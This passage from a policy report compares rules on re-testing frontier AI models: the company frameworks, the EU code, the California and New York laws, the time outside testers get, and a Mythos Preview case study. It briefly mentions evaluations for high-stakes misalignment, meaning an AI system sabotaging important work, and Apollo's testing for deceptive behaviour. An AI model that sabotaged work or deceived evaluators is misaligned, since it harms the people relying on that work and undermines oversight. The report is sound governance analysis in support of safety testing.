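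Anthropic knew about this gap. Version 2.2 of its policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic explained that it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Davidson and colleagues, whose survey the policy links to, estimate that a single such improvement could raise performance more than a fourfold increase in compute would. Under version 2.2, that improvement might not require a new test for months.

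The policy did allow for some of this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment at any time. The testers also had to make an informal forecast of how much the results would improve with further training and better elicitation before the next assessment. A good forecast would have given some protection against a large jump, but Anthropic described forecasting as an open research question.

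### What the companies' frameworks require now

Anthropic dropped the numerical triggers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and must include capability test results for each model. The report doesn't have to coincide with a new model's release, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together.

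Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis between reports in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

The rule for public models refers to earlier analyses of chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (an AI system sabotaging important work) and automated research. The rule for internal models covers only misalignment and automated research. Neither rule mentions cyberattacks, so a new checkpoint that improved only at hacking would not clearly require an analysis.

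These are duties to publish, and they lead to new tests only because a credible analysis needs recent results. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. The three-day delay was minor, but Anthropic's difficulty with the safety margin supports that view.

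Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. After a post-training run, it checks various checkpoints for material changes in capability since the last one it fully assessed. The check considers the model's origin, size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. The company may also run short automated versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

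A later version needs another full assessment only if it both has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google DeepMind believes that this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This makes sense for a model far below every threshold, because even a large gain might not matter.

The initial check is the weak point because general benchmarks may barely change when a model gets much better at one dangerous skill, and the more specific tests are optional. The company may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

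Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold its existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include new frontier models, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains. They also include changes in deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights, that mean an earlier assessment no longer applies. The framework covers more kinds of change than either of the other two policies, but OpenAI can't know whether an incremental update has unexpectedly large gains until it tests the update.

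Incidents play a smaller part in these frameworks. Google DeepMind uses incidents and its monitoring of released models to improve its risk assessments. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a deployed model turned out to be able to pass a test for dangerous capabilities that it had earlier failed, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review existing uses.

### How outsiders grade the commitments

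METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve published frameworks addressed when or how often the company would run its tests. The exceptions were those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The count shows only that a framework mentions the subject, so a promise to test "as appropriate" can count the same as a promise to test every six months.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded how strong the same twelve companies' written commitments were. The researchers, from SaferAI, based their 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion as a percentage, with supporting quotations, reasons and suggested improvements.

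Anthropic had the highest overall grade, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

How often companies test is only a small part of these overall grades. It is most closely related to continuous monitoring, which Stelling and colleagues group with safeguards under risk treatment. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and the best practices combined would have scored 54%. For risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how companies set risk limits and thresholds, the figures were 17% and 39%.

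The grades measure documents, so a company that tests every checkpoint but promises little would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, and they depend on the researchers' judgement and their chosen standards, which come from industries with decades of experience. But Stelling and colleagues identify a problem that directly affects re-testing. Phrases such as "may consider" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. In its 2026 framework, for instance, Google DeepMind says it "may" run its early warning tests more often if progress speeds up, so an outsider could not show that the company had broken that commitment.

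### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, which has the most detailed rules on re-testing. Signatories run quick tests throughout a model's life at trigger points they define themselves, based for example on time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access.

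They must also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and describe it in a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. They must update this report if they have reason to think their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents and material changes from further post-training, new tools or more computing power during use. Google DeepMind's 2026 condition for a further assessment uses very similar wording.

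A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. A silent update that greatly improved a model's hacking ability would therefore break the code, although the developer initially decides whether a change is material.

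California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or specify how large a modification must be to count as substantial. The developer explains in its framework how it decides that.

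A voluntary promise to re-test can still be legally enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Precise promises are easier to enforce, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal a dangerous checkpoint before its release, but only if the developer has assessed that checkpoint.

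New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Among other duties, it requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Such a report may lead a developer to test the model again, but reporting an incident and repeating an evaluation are separate duties.

Anthropic's current policy provides for an outside audit about once a year of whether the company followed its own procedures, but Anthropic says the audit does not cover "substantive outcomes". A company could pass because it published every report on time, even if one report relied on results from an outdated checkpoint.

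### How much time outside testers get

A duty to re-test achieves little if the testers have only a few days. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published figures on how long outside testers get. The list was compiled with the help of an AI model and only partly checked by hand, and it omits tests of undisclosed length.

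| Model | Tester | Time reported | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days | Not specified |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | First checkpoint received four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Access began 7 days before release | An early checkpoint |
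| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days | Not specified |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | Not specified |

METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks, about as long as the code recommends, and its evaluation took three of them. The other access periods in the table were much shorter. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, 15% of the recommended minimum. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, but they need time to study the failures, improve the scaffold and try again. On a range like Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra typically needed nearly two days to succeed, three days would leave no time for a second round.

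Testing early gives outside evaluators more time, but the model may change afterwards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

Giving testers two checkpoints can help if they have time to run the same tests on both. They can then say whether the later checkpoint differs and repeat the slower tests only if it does. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, two checkpoints and eight days in total to test them.

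In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another arrangement, in which third-party evaluators would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training instead of waiting for the company to send them a checkpoint. They might notice a jump in ability within days and ask for a full test before anyone outside the company used the model. But this depends on whether they can see every major checkpoint, run their own tests and publish what they find. Evaluators who see only the checkpoints the company selects would have much the same problem as outside testers have now.

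### Applying the rules to Mythos Preview

Anthropic has not published the dates of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints or the training that separated them, so the table assumes that they shared the same pre-training and that the newer one had only received more post-training. Some of the rules were not in force in spring 2026 or apply to other companies, so the table shows what each rule would have required for these checkpoints if it had applied.

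| Rule | Would it have required a test of the newer checkpoint? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026: fourfold compute or six months | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: sixfold compute or three months | Probably not |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not for better hacking alone |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A quick check, and a full assessment if the gain undermined the case for release |
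| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, if the gain was unexpectedly large and existing safeguards did not address the risk |
| EU code of practice | Yes, before the newer checkpoint replaced one already on the market, if the change was material |
| California | No, but possibly a new public report |

The numerical rules fail to require a new test because effective compute would not have changed and the interval was probably too short, since AISI published its two sets of results in consecutive months. A calendar rule that assumes steady progress could also badly underestimate a jump like the one between the model's two versions in Epoch AI's index.

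Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was in effect when the company released the model on 7 April. In May, Anthropic revised its rule on analyses between reports, so the table uses the July version. Even if Anthropic considered the newer checkpoint significantly more capable, it could argue that a release to selected partners was not a public deployment.

Under Google DeepMind's current rule, the end of a post-training run would have prompted a check. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", which looks like a meaningful new capability. But a check based on general benchmarks might not have revealed it, and the company would have had to choose to run a cyber range or a similar test to detect it.

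Whether the EU code required a new assessment depends on which version the partners received. If Anthropic released the newer checkpoint on 7 April, as Epoch AI believes, the full assessment before release should have covered it, and no separate trigger was needed. If Anthropic gave it to partners later, the code would have required a new assessment first, provided the model was on the EU market and the change was material. If Anthropic sent it only to AISI, nothing new had reached the market.

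California's law similarly counts giving a model to partners for their own use as deployment, but not giving it to an outside body mainly for evaluation. If the partners had received the newer checkpoint to replace an earlier one, Anthropic would have had to decide whether it was a substantially modified version and, if so, publish a new report.

Anthropic's own tests could have met most of these requirements, since it mainly tested the final checkpoint before release. None of the three company frameworks would have required Anthropic to send the newer checkpoint to AISI. A full assessment under the EU code does normally include independent outside evaluators, but the developer chooses them and can use an exemption if it finds nobody suitable.
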